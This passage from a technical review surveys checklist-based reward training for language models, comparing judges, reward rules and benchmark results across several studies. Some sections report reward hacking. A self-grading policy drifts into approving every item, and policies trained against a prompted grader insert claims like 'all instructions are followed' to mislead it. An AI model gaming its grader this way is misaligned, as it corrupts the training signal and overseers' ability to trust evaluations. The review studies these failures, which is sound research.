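The researchers also varied the checklist and the judge separately. They compared checklists written by the untrained policy, checklists written by DeepSeek-R1, and the true constraints stored in the dataset. They stopped these runs at step 200 to save computation, so the scores are lower than in the main results.

| Source of the checklist | IFEval, 20B judge | IFEval, 120B judge |
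|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| True constraints | 85.9 | 86.6 |

The policy scored 87.2 at the same step with the exact programs, and 4.8 points lower with DeepSeek-R1's checklists and the 20B judge. Replacing the checklists with the true constraints recovered 3.5 of those points, so imperfect checklists accounted for more of the gap than the judge's remaining errors did.

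A good checklist also made the choice of judge less important. Switching from the 20B judge to the 120B judge added 5.9 points with the untrained policy's checklists, 1.6 with DeepSeek-R1's and 0.7 with the true constraints. A better judge helps more when an item is vague or combines several requirements, because the judge has to infer what the user wanted, than when the item is as clear as "Does the response avoid the word 'travel'?"

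Even good checklist items don't help if the judge is too weak to apply them reliably. When a fixed copy of the untrained policy graded responses against DeepSeek-R1's checklists, the trained policy scored 73.8, almost exactly its score before training.

These results come from constraints that a program can check, and the balance may differ for more subjective work. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, using the same checklists with five different judges. As in *Rubrics as Rewards*, each judge read the full checklist and gave one score. The policy's score on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. The choice of judge accounted for about half of the largest gain.

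The quality of single verdicts can depend on the judge, but small errors also accumulate when a reward requires every item to pass. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) points out that if each of ten items wrongly fails 5% of correct responses, only about 60% of those responses pass all ten. With the 20B judge's acceptance rate of 0.873 and independent errors, a complete response would pass all six items only 44% of the time, slightly below the 48% rate for the judge's single verdicts. Requiring every item to pass would therefore lose much of the benefit of grading them separately.

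### When the policy grades itself

Soft-SVeRL, the method the paper is named after, uses the policy as its own judge, so it doesn't need a separate judge model and could work where no stronger judge exists. In the simplest version, however, the policy's IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 by step 400, even as its measured reward improved. The researchers call this always-yes collapse, because the policy ends up answering yes for nearly every checklist item, whether or not the response satisfies it.

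A policy with a separate judge can raise its reward only by changing its responses, though some of those changes may exploit the judge's mistakes. When the same parameters write and grade, an update can also raise the reward by making the grading more lenient. The basic training objective doesn't favor better writing over easier grading. The model's writing and grading are also likely to share weaknesses. If it miscounts words while writing, it may miscount them in the same way while checking.

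Once the grader marks everything "yes", its rewards can no longer improve the responses. In the earlier run, where the judge was a fixed copy of the policy, the trained policy didn't improve over 200 steps, but it didn't get worse either. This suggests that weak grading alone doesn't cause the collapse.

Soft-SVeRL uses three remedies:

- **Labeled examples:** The model also trains as a grader on responses whose correct item verdicts are known. This gives it a standard that doesn't depend on its own opinion.
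- **Recent responses:** The model grades each item several times, and Soft-SVeRL adds clear results to the grader's training data. An item counts as satisfied if at least 75% of the votes are yes and as failed if no more than 37.5% are. With eight votes, that means at least six or at most three, and results in between are left out.
- **A penalty for saying yes:** If a response doesn't pass every item, training discourages the yes votes that its items received.

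The penalty discourages correct yes votes as well as mistaken ones. Suppose the policy grades its own moon table, whose only fault is one explanation over 20 words. Most of its votes on length are no, but one is a mistaken yes, which the penalty correctly discourages. The penalty also discourages the yes votes for the correct answer and the two columns, although those votes are right. This is probably why a strong penalty worked less well than a weak one.

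| Self-grading setup, after 100 steps | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9 |
| Labeled examples, three votes, strong penalty | 74.8 |
| Labeled examples, three votes, weak penalty | 75.6 |
| Recent responses added, three votes | 76.3 |
| Recent responses added, eight votes | 77.0 |

The best version gained 3.1 points. Using an external 20B judge with DeepSeek-R1's checklists produced a gain of 8.5 points, although that run lasted 200 steps. The long-term stability of the remedies is also uncertain because the runs were short, and the unprotected model was scored after four times as many steps.

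Soft-SVeRL also relies partly on outside supervision, because it needs the labeled examples. This fits a wider pattern in Gupta and Joshi's survey, where rewards that models generate for themselves tend to collapse in long training runs on large datasets, but a small amount of external checking can recover most of the lost performance.

Keeping the judge fixed is another way to stop it from becoming more lenient. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen copy of the starting model to judge the model being trained on creative writing. The copy compared pairs of responses on one criterion at a time, and the researchers added a new criterion every 100 steps. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, kept improving past 1,000 steps, and people preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The frozen Command R7B judge produced no such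 gain, but it gave yes/no verdicts on exact constraints. A model may be able to tell which of two stories is better even if it can't reliably count their sentences.

### One policy and familiar constraints

The same-judge comparison used one 7-billion-parameter policy and two judges from the same family. Two judges are too few to show how quickly the checklist's advantage shrinks as judges improve, or whether judges from other developers would follow the same pattern. The experiment isolates the effect of the checklist format, but it didn't include a learned reward model, so it doesn't show whether Soft-RLVR would beat a scorer such as Skywork.

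The training constraints belonged to the same 25 types as IFEval's. The researchers chose this overlap so that they could compare the judges with exact programs, but it probably makes the gains larger than they would be on unfamiliar constraints. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench to test constraints that models haven't seen in training, found that most models overfit a small set of constraints and generalize poorly.

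In *VerIF*, Peng and colleagues trained on five broad categories of constraint and saw clear gains on most IFEval types, including some that the training data didn't cover. The two types that concern a response's language and how it starts or ends didn't clearly improve. The Cohere policies' better math scores also suggest that checklist training taught them more than how to satisfy IFEval's rules, but Cohere's experiment didn't test unfamiliar constraints or open-ended requests without an exact answer key.

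## Human-written checklists and a trained grader: Meta's RIFL and later work

Most of the policies in the earlier experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their judges were prompted general language models. Meta tried checklist rewards on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, and trained a grader on human verdicts to supply the rewards. He, Li and colleagues (2025) call this method Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL) in *AdvancedIF*. It raised Maverick's score on their new benchmark, also called AdvancedIF, from 51.4 to 58.1. They didn't train a policy with a reward model for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether a reward model would have helped as much.

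### Instructions spread over a conversation

AdvancedIF has 1,645 prompts in three categories. The single-turn prompts each contain six or more instructions. The carried-context prompts come at the end of conversations that average almost eight turns, and the answer must respect facts or instructions from earlier turns. The last category tests whether a model follows system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation.

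Experts at the data company Surge wrote every prompt and its checklist, and they kept only prompts on which a language model had failed. One checklist, for a list of hikes in the Ozarks, requires five to eight hikes in order of duration, each trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header, and replacements for two trails from the previous turn. OpenAI's o3-mini model grades the items, and a response counts as correct only if it satisfies all of them. GPT-5 did best in the original tests, with an average of 77.9%.

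He and colleagues also tested RIFL on MultiChallenge, an older benchmark of 273 conversations built by another group. It covers four skills: following earlier instructions, using earlier facts without a reminder, editing the right version of a text, and staying consistent with earlier answers.

### The generator, the grader and the reward

RIFL uses three copies of Llama 4 Maverick, one to write checklists, one to grade responses and one as the policy. People wrote the training prompts, but the first copy wrote the checklists for those prompts.

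The generator learned from thousands of expert checklists for other prompts. To test it, the Meta team had a language model match the generated items with the experts' items. The team scored the matches with F1, which combines the share of generated items that experts had also written with the share of expert items that the generator found. F1 rose from 0.639 before training to 0.790 after it.

The grader learned from experts who had marked each checklist item yes or no for a given response and explained why. It was first trained to imitate these assessments on about 5,000 prompts, then trained with reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, where its reward was the share of its yes-or-no answers that matched the experts'.

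| Grader | Agreement with experts (F1) |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick with a prompt only | 0.515 |
| After imitation | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini with a prompt only | 0.723 |

Training therefore brought Maverick level with a model that reasons before it answers, though its score of 0.728 still leaves many disagreements with the experts. Like a reward model, RIFL's grader is trained on human judgments, and RLCF has the advantage of not needing them. But the experts' verdicts on each checklist item show which requirements a response failed, which a preference between two responses doesn't.

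The policy gets a reward only if its response satisfies every checklist item. In the hiking example, one response satisfied six of the seven items but left its headers in plain bold, so it would earn 0.

Early in the project, policies learned to mislead the grader with remarks such as "all instructions are followed." In response, the Meta team added two items to every checklist. One requires a response without artifacts such as long self-evaluation, and the other requires that the last sentence isn't cut off. A response that fails either item earns no reward under RIFL. RLCF's universal requirement is a similar fixed item, but it contributes only part of the score.

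### The gains are largest for system prompts

| Benchmark | Before RIFL | After RIFL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, single-turn (402 prompts) | 60.7 | 66.4 | +5.7 |
| AdvancedIF, carried context (736) | 51.0 | 56.4 | +5.4 |
| AdvancedIF, system prompt (507) | 42.4 | 51.5 | +9.1 |
| AdvancedIF, average of the three | 51.4 | 58.1 | +6.7 |
| MultiChallenge | 37.4 | 40.3 | +2.9 |
| IFEval | 89.9 | 90.0 | +0.1 |

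The AdvancedIF gain amounts to about 109 more correct responses, too many to be explained by the choice of prompts. But AdvancedIF is the benchmark closest to the training data, since Surge wrote the prompts for both and the grader's training examples follow the same format. The evidence from other benchmarks is much weaker. The 2.9-point difference on MultiChallenge amounts to about eight conversations, and its standard error would be about four points if the two scores came from separate samples. IFEval had little room for improvement.

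### What the ablations measured

He and colleagues varied the grader, the extra items and the reward. Only the reward comparison comes with benchmark scores.

Meta's researchers report that a policy trained against the prompted version of Maverick learned to exploit the grader's weaknesses, and that the trained grader was harder to exploit. Their example is a request for a dragon-themed birthday invitation with only five exclamation points. The policy trained with the prompted grader wrote an invitation, then kept recounting its exclamation points and rewriting the text until the response broke off. The other policy wrote one clean invitation, but it contained ten exclamation points, so training with the better grader had discouraged the rambling but had not taught the policy to count.

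The comparison for the extra items is similar. When asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class, the policy trained without those items added notes on how its jokes met the requirements, then revised the set repeatedly. The policy trained with them wrote five jokes and stopped. These examples illustrate the problem, but without scores we can't tell how much either measure contributed to the 6.7 points.

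The reward comparison used the same checklists and grader and changed only the rule for combining item verdicts. The three rules were all-or-nothing, partial credit and a mixed reward that averaged the two. The hiking response, which met six of its seven items, would earn 0 under all-or-nothing, 0.86 under partial credit and 0.43 under the mixed reward.

| Reward | Single-turn | Carried context | System prompt | Average |
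|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Mixed | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Partial credit | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

Partial credit improved the average by 2.2 points over the untrained policy, a third of what the all-or-nothing reward achieved.

Two rows of the category scores probably contain misprints. The mixed reward's single-turn score and reported average are both 55.7, but its three category scores average 52.8. If the reported average is right, the single-turn score should be 64.3. In the partial-credit row, the single-turn and carried-context scores look swapped, because every other version of the model does better on single-turn prompts. With both corrections, the three rewards score within about two points of each other on single-turn prompts, and most of the all-or-nothing reward's lead comes from conversations.

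He et al. suggest that the all-or-nothing reward did better because AdvancedIF scores responses the same way, and because partial credit may let more of the grader's errors on individual items into the reward. The policy's starting ability probably mattered too. Maverick already satisfied the whole checklist on about half of AdvancedIF's prompts. If it did as well in training, nearly every group of eight responses would contain both successes and failures, and a policy can learn from that contrast without partial credit.

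This ablation also shows that RIFL's gain depends on more than the checklist and the grader. Changing the rule for combining verdicts, with the same checklists and grader, moved the average by 4.5 points, two thirds of RIFL's total gain. Separating the effects of the checklist and the grader would take at least two more runs: one with the prompted grader, scored on the benchmarks, and one in which the trained grader gives a single verdict without a checklist. The closest evidence is from Cohere's experiment, where better checklists closed more of the gap to exact grading than a better judge would have, but that experiment used constraints that a program could check.

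### ComplexConstraints: expert items and an untrained grader

Surge published its own training experiment in June 2026. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini as the grader, with a prompt and no extra training, and adjusted the checklists to suit it.

Experts wrote 1,000 single-turn tasks, mostly business writing, scheduling and similar office work. Each task had 10 to 40 checklist items, with a median of 19. Before writing the items, the experts restated what the user wanted. For example, one user asked for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarizing an economics article in Spanish. A checklist based on the literal request would have rewarded beginner vocabulary lists, which this user didn't need.

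The writers then tested each item on an AI judge. They graded a reference response by hand and checked that the judge agreed. They then edited the response so that the correct verdict changed, and checked whether the judge's verdict changed too. An item requiring a poem to avoid alliteration failed this test because the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration. The writers fixed the item by defining alliteration as the repetition of stressed initial consonants.

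The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on about 900 of the tasks with a partial-credit reward. On the held-out tasks, the share of items it satisfied rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters reached 73.9% without this training.

Five months later, in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained a recent NVIDIA model on the same kind of data. The model has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. The grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, was instructed not to treat a response's claims about itself as evidence. The next table gives the scores of both policies before and after training.

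| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Nemotron 3.5 Super |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2 → 36.6 | 50.6 → 58.3 |
| Single-turn | 34.1 → 40.1 | 59.2 → 66.8 |
| Carried context | 28.8 → 35.9 | 53.1 → 60.2 |
| System prompt | 22.5 → 34.9 | 39.5 → 48.0 |
| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1 → 51.2 | 58.3 → 66.6 |
| Keeping to earlier instructions | 23.6 → 45.7 | 74.8 → 81.2 |
| Using earlier facts | 59.5 → 65.3 | 60.7 → 70.0 |
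| Staying consistent | 33.5 → 44.0 | 52.6 → 55.7 |
| Editing the right version | not given | 45.0 → 59.4 |

Both policies improved on conversations even though they trained only on single-turn requests. Mehta and colleagues think both tasks require keeping track of many requirements, whether they arrive in one prompt or over ten turns, but they haven't tested this explanation. On AdvancedIF, scores improved most on system prompts, as they did with RIFL. All three policies also had their lowest starting scores on system prompts.

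Mehta and colleagues point out that their 8.4-point gain on AdvancedIF exceeds RIFL's 6.7, although RIFL had human grading data on thousands of prompts and its training was closer to the test. They call the comparison only suggestive because the policies and training methods differ. A policy that starts at 28% also has more room to improve than one that starts at 51%, and they ran the training only once. Small training sets also carry some risk. In a demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026), another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 321 of AdvancedIF's own single-turn prompts. Its average checklist score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined.

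AdvancedIF is also a less independent test than it seems. Mehta and Chen note that Surge experts wrote its prompts and checklists for Meta, although Mehta and colleagues describe it as the work of different checklist authors. Surge therefore supplied both the training data and the test, and it has a commercial interest in showing that expert checklists work. Results on MultiChallenge, which other researchers built, are stronger evidence of transfer.

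### Partial credit for a weak policy, a bonus for a strong one

Surge's use of partial credit seems to conflict with RIFL's finding that partial credit was the weakest of three rewards. One possible explanation is that the policies were different. Before training, Qwen3-4B satisfied 57.9% of items. If misses were independent, it would complete a 19-item checklist about once in 30,000 attempts. Misses cluster in practice, so the true rate is higher, but an all-or-nothing reward would still be zero for almost every response.

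Nemotron 3.5 Super could already satisfy every item on 27.3% of the public ComplexConstraints tasks. For this model, Mehta and Chen combined the two rewards:

$$R = \frac{c + 0.5\,a}{1.5}$$

where $c$ is the share of items satisfied and $a$ is 1 if the response satisfies all of them and 0 otherwise. On a 20-item checklist, going from 18 satisfied items to 19 adds 0.03 to the reward, and going from 19 to 20 adds 0.37. The policy can learn from incomplete answers but gains far more from finishing the list. Mehta and Chen didn't compare this formula with other rewards, so its effect is unknown.

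### Results outside the training format

Unlike Cohere's experiment, the Nemotron experiment includes IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints. Programs grade the responses, so a policy can't raise its score by matching an AI judge's preferences. The share of constraints that Nemotron satisfied rose from 72.3% to 76.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.4 to 6.7 points for the gain. The intervals for the gains on AdvancedIF (5.8 to 9.7 points) and MultiChallenge (5.5 to 11.2 points) are also well above zero. These intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

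The changed answers to one MultiChallenge conversation show what the policy learned. The user mentions having high blood pressure and wanting to lose weight, then later asks for a week of workouts to share with a training partner who has asthma and wants to gain muscle. In eight attempts, the untrained model never planned for the user's own weight loss. After training, the model passed in five of eight attempts, the only five in which its reasoning returned to that goal.

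The policy also used less decoration, and the share of IFBench answers with unrequested bold type fell from 17.1% to 5.8%. Training with the Skywork reward model seems to have had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This caution lowered the policy's success rate from 56.9% to 33.3% on one type of constraint, which requires each line to be indented further than the last. The trained policy more often put those lines in a code block, whose unindented markers break the pattern.

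The two Surge papers compare each trained policy with its untrained version, not with one trained with a reward model. They add to the evidence that checklist training works at different scales, but they add nothing to what RLCF's small-model experiments showed about how it compares with reward models.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers' technical reports describe the rewards they chose for large models. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. It warns that developers often document these practices only partially. "Rubric" can also mean general criteria for a category of tasks rather than a list of yes/no items for one instruction.

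*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the clearest break with conventional reward models. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced models that output a single number with "rubric-guided RL data" and a generative reward model, a language model that evaluates responses in words. The policy itself does this grading, and DeepSeek also trains its judgment with reinforcement learning. Cohere's self-grading policy drifted toward approving everything when it had no outside labels, but DeepSeek uses some human annotations, which it describes as minimal but diverse. It calls the resulting scores highly robust.

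Xiaomi has moved toward more detailed checklists. In January, *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) described an AI judge that scored helpfulness and safety against detailed rubrics and reference answers. By October, Xiaomi was using yes/no items for professional tasks such as preparing documents and updating databases. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), programs check exact properties, and a fine-tuned version of Xiaomi's own model grades the rest. A reviewing agent compares the verdicts with sample attempts and rewrites items that are too strict or too lenient. For open-ended visual design, Xiaomi combines such criteria with direct comparisons between responses, because fixed rules capture aesthetic quality poorly.

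NVIDIA, by contrast, still relies on preferences for general helpfulness. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites evidence that generative reward models generalize better than Bradley–Terry ones and reduce the risk of reward hacking. NVIDIA trained its own on human preference data and some synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes the same approach, in which the reward model reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. The Chinese developer StepFun likewise uses a generative reward model for most tasks without a checkable answer, comparing each response with a fixed reference. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) mentions a checklist-style judge only for research reports, with "partially satisfied" as a third possible verdict.

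*GLM-5* (2026) explains why its developer, Z.ai, combines rules, learned outcome reward models and generative reward models. Rules are precise but cover only what a program can express. Outcome reward models give steady scores and make training efficient, but policies exploit them more easily. Generative reward models are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. Z.ai also adds responses written by human experts as examples of style, because training only on model-generated text tends to make answers verbose and formulaic.

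## Checklist rewards for open-ended answers: chat, medicine and science

A user who asks what to cook for friends or how to treat a patient may state no requirements, so the checklist writer has to work out what a good answer contains. Checklist rewards have still trained better policies than single overall scores in chat, medicine and science. In medicine, part of this advantage came from giving reference answers to the checklist writer but not to the single-score judge.

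### Chat: more weight for items that separate responses

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the Skywork reward model beat checklists on AlpacaEval. In *Check Your Work*, Cook and colleagues report the opposite order. Training Qwen3-8B with their checklists improved its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 11.8%, more than training with reward models that score the whole response or with earlier checklist methods. The abstract doesn't name the reward models or give the margins, and the 11.8% could be percentage points or a relative gain.

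Their method of combining items, discriminative variance weighting (DIVA), addresses a weakness of plain averages, which can hide differences between responses. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) compared rewards for several responses to the same prompt. A weighted average of all the criteria varied less between responses than the score for any one group of criteria, such as accuracy or completeness.

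DIVA gives more weight to items on which the responses differ. For yes/no verdicts, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* writes the reward for response $i$ as follows, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero:

$$R_i = \frac{\sum_k V_k\, s_{ik}}{\sum_k V_k}, \qquad V_k = p_k(1-p_k)$$

Here $s_{ik}$ is 1 if response $i$ satisfies item $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_k$ is the share of responses in the group that satisfy the item. The weight $V_k$ is the variance of the verdicts. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the responses pass, and zero when all pass or all fail.

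Suppose a user asks what to cook for three friends, one of whom is vegetarian, and the policy writes four responses.

| | A | B | C | D | Variance | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a dish | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 0% |
| Dish has no meat or fish | yes | yes | no | no | 0.25 | 57% |
| Gives quantities | no | no | yes | no | 0.1875 | 43% |
| Reward with equal weights | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | | |
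| Reward with DIVA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | | |

Equal weights give A, B and C the same score. DIVA ranks A and B, the two vegetarian dishes, above C, which gives quantities for a dish the vegetarian can't eat. In GRPO, the advantages of A, B, C and D are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73 with equal weights, and 0.76, 0.76, 0.15 and −1.68 with DIVA.

The item that every response passes drops out, but that alone doesn't change a GRPO update. Removing it only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO corrects for both. The advantages here differ from those with three equal weights only because the two remaining items are weighted unequally. Deleting unanimous items could matter more for a method that uses the raw size of reward gaps, such as a filter on DPO pairs. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, between 52% and 81% of items received the same verdict for every response in a group,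 depending on the policy and dataset.

Variance is an imperfect measure of an item's importance. If only one response in a group of eight satisfies an item, the item gets less than half the weight of one that splits the group evenly. A difficult requirement therefore gets less weight when the policy is just beginning to meet it. *MatrixReward* (2026) also derives weights from variation, but combines them with separate importance weights because variation doesn't show how important an item is for the request. It also reduces the weight of items that rank the responses in nearly the same way as each other. Variation can also come from an inconsistent judge, so *RAR^2* (2026) separates stable differences between responses from noise in the judge's scores for the same response.

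*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* tests DIVA on medical, scientific and general questions, with Qwen3.5-4B as the policy. Before training, the policy earned 70.0% of the available checklist points on average.

| Weights used in training | Share of checklist points earned |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 73.8 |
| DIVA | 73.1 |
| POW3R: fixed weights, adjusted for how much responses differ | 74.7 |
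| Item response model | 75.5 |

The test favors fixed weights because it scores policies on the same weighted points that the fixed-weight policy trained on. It also uses yes/no verdicts, while DIVA was designed for graded scores, and each policy had only one training run. DIVA's 0.7-point deficit is therefore weak evidence against it. The item response model treats checklist items like exam questions of varying difficulty and estimates the overall quality that best explains a response's passes and failures. It scored best here, but with two other policies it did about as well as fixed weights.

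### Medicine and science: checklists against direct ratings

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI tested checklist rewards on questions that require expert knowledge. Starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, they used GRPO to train one policy on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical checklists and o3-mini wrote the science ones, both using reference answers. The checklists averaged 7.5 items, each labeled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. GPT-4o-mini graded 16 responses to each question.

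In the main baseline, the same judge rated each response from 1 to 10 without a checklist. The best checklist method beat it by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative, so a 31% gain would take a score of 24 to about 31, and a 7% gain would take 35 to about 37.5.

The direct rating was at a disadvantage because the judge had no reference answer. When the researchers gave the judge one, the checklist's lead became small. In another experiment, they trained on HealthBench's own prompts and tested on 1,000 others, which helps to separate the two effects.

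| How the judge rated responses | HealthBench, no reference answers | HealthBench, with reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Without a checklist | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| With a checklist | 32.0 | 35.9 |

In the bottom row, the model that wrote the checklists was given the reference answers. Checklists added 8.1 points without reference answers and 4.2 points with them, but a reference answer alone helped almost as much as a checklist written without one. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest checklist method beat rating against a reference by only 0.3 points, which doesn't support their claim that it "significantly surpasses" that approach. On a HealthBench sample of the same size, Liu and colleagues found confidence intervals of about two points either way.

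Checklists don't have to be written by a much stronger model to be useful. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the checklists without reference answers, the trained policy scored 31.9, close to the 32.4 with checklists from o3-mini. GPT-4o's checklists led to a somewhat higher score of 34.2. Checklists written by people led to a score of 34.8, about the same as the 35.9 from synthetic checklists based on reference answers.

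### General criteria or a list for each question?

Gunjal's team also tried one fixed list of criteria for every question: whether the response was correct, complete, concise and helpful. The fixed list did worse than question-specific checklists, and the researchers concluded that general criteria miss what a particular question requires.

*ARES* (2026), which generates questions and checklists from ordinary documents, found more mixed results. General criteria produced higher scores than question-specific ones on HealthBench (46.0 compared with 41.5) and on WritingBench, a test of writing (39.2 compared with 38.2). On IFEval, the question-specific checklists produced the higher score (54.9 compared with 45.7). A possible explanation is that a checklist written for one question covers a requirement such as a word limit well but leaves out qualities that most good medical answers share.

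A larger model shows a similar trade-off. Rubicon-Preview is a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on criteria from a large prepared collection. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), it improved on several open-ended benchmarks, especially Arena-Hard v2.0, but got worse on IFEval and IFBench. The content of the criteria therefore seems to matter at least as much as the use of a checklist, but the comparisons differ in too many other ways to show which general criteria work best.

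### Separate verdicts or one score for the whole list

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways to turn a checklist into a reward. In explicit combination, the judge gives a yes/no verdict on each item, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. In implicit combination, the judge is given the whole list, including the labels, and returns one rating from 1 to 10. The single-verdict judge in Cohere's experiment was not given the checklist.

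An example from the medical dataset shows how the two can differ. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. Suppose a response does the calculation correctly and then recommends the full 780.

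| Item | Label | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 | pass |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 | fail |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 | fail |
| Shows the calculation | Important | 0.7 | pass |
| Uses the patient's data correctly | Important | 0.7 | pass |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 | pass |
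| Avoids leaving out the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | fail |

The response recommends about five times the safe dose and still earns 2.7 of 5.3 points, a reward of 0.51. A judge that reads the whole list could give the response 2 out of 10 because of the dose alone. It could also overlook the dose, and its single rating wouldn't show that it had.

Implicit combination produced the strongest policies overall. Fixed weights make the reward easier to interpret, but Gunjal's team found them brittle and hard to tune. Broad coverage seems to have helped more than careful weighting, however. In a separate test on HealthBench, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8, and removing the pitfall items left it at 37.2. Keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9.

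*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a much larger advantage for implicit combination. Over three training runs with an 8-billion-parameter policy, implicit combination averaged 47.6, compared with 29.5 for the standard checklist reward. The paper's proposed method, which reorganizes the checklist into broader dimensions, averaged 45.8. Grouping the original items and requiring every item in a group to pass recovered 11.4 of that method's 16.3-point gain. In the bicarbonate example, such a rule could group the formula, calculation and dose, so correct arithmetic would earn nothing if the recommended dose was unsafe.

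### The same checklists with different judges

With implicit combination, the judge sets each item's weight, so training with a different judge can produce a different policy from the same checklists. In their five-judge experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Gunjal's medical and science datasets. GPT-4o-mini graded the resulting policies on the English part of HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the training judges, so the researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer, regrade most of the medical answers.

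| Judge used in training | HealthBench, graded by GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench, graded by GLM-5.3-Flash | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 25.7 | not given | 37.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 29.6 | 28.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.9 | 29.0 | 37.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.2 | not given | 38.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 | 38.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 | 38.4 |
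| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, filtered | **36.4** | **35.5** | **39.3** |

The HealthBench scores of policies trained with a single judge differ by up to 4.3 points, but their ranking depends on the grader. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini lost about three points under the new grader, while the one trained with DeepSeek lost less than one and became the best of the single-judge policies. Training and testing with the same judge had apparently inflated the first policy's score. Gunjal's experiments also used GPT-4o-mini for both training and testing, but so did their baselines, so the comparisons with those baselines are more reliable than the absolute scores.

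The judges differ partly in strictness. In one training example, a checklist required the response to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The response argued that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash, rated it 1.96. Across four runs with two judges, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of the cases where they strongly disagreed. Being equally generous to every response does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group average, but a judge that misses a violation can reward the wrong response.

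Averaging two judges' ratings didn't solve the problem. Policies scored 29.6 with Gemini as the judge, 33.8 with DeepSeek, and 30.7 with the average of their ratings. The researchers then left out the roughly 5% of responses on which the two ratings differed most, by giving them the group's average reward so that their advantage was zero. This raised the score to 34.7.

The best method used both DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges and gave more weight to the more confident one. The researchers measured confidence by looking at the probabilities each judge assigned to the ratings from 1 to 5. A judge that put nearly all its probability on one rating counted for more than one that spread it over several. Without the filter, this method scored 33.0, slightly below either judge alone.

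Some of these differences may be due to chance. The HealthBench confidence intervals extend about one point either way, but they account only for the choice of test prompts, not for variation between training runs. In a smaller test with Gemini and DeepSeek, leaving out 9%, 5% and 2% of responses gave scores of 30.1, 33.0 and 27.3, compared with 31.4 with none left out. This uneven pattern suggests that a single run's score can be several points too high or too low. The finding that the choice of judge affects scores is better supported than the exact ranking of the judges.

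The choice of judge also affected answer length. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 97% of responses reached a limit of about 4,000 characters in a shorter HealthBench test, up from 4% before training. The trained policy scored 20.8 under that limit, below the untrained policy's 26.6, although it had done well when it could write at length. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty cut the average response to less than half its length and raised the score on the same test from 29.6 to 31.4.

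### Smaller gains on the test without checklists

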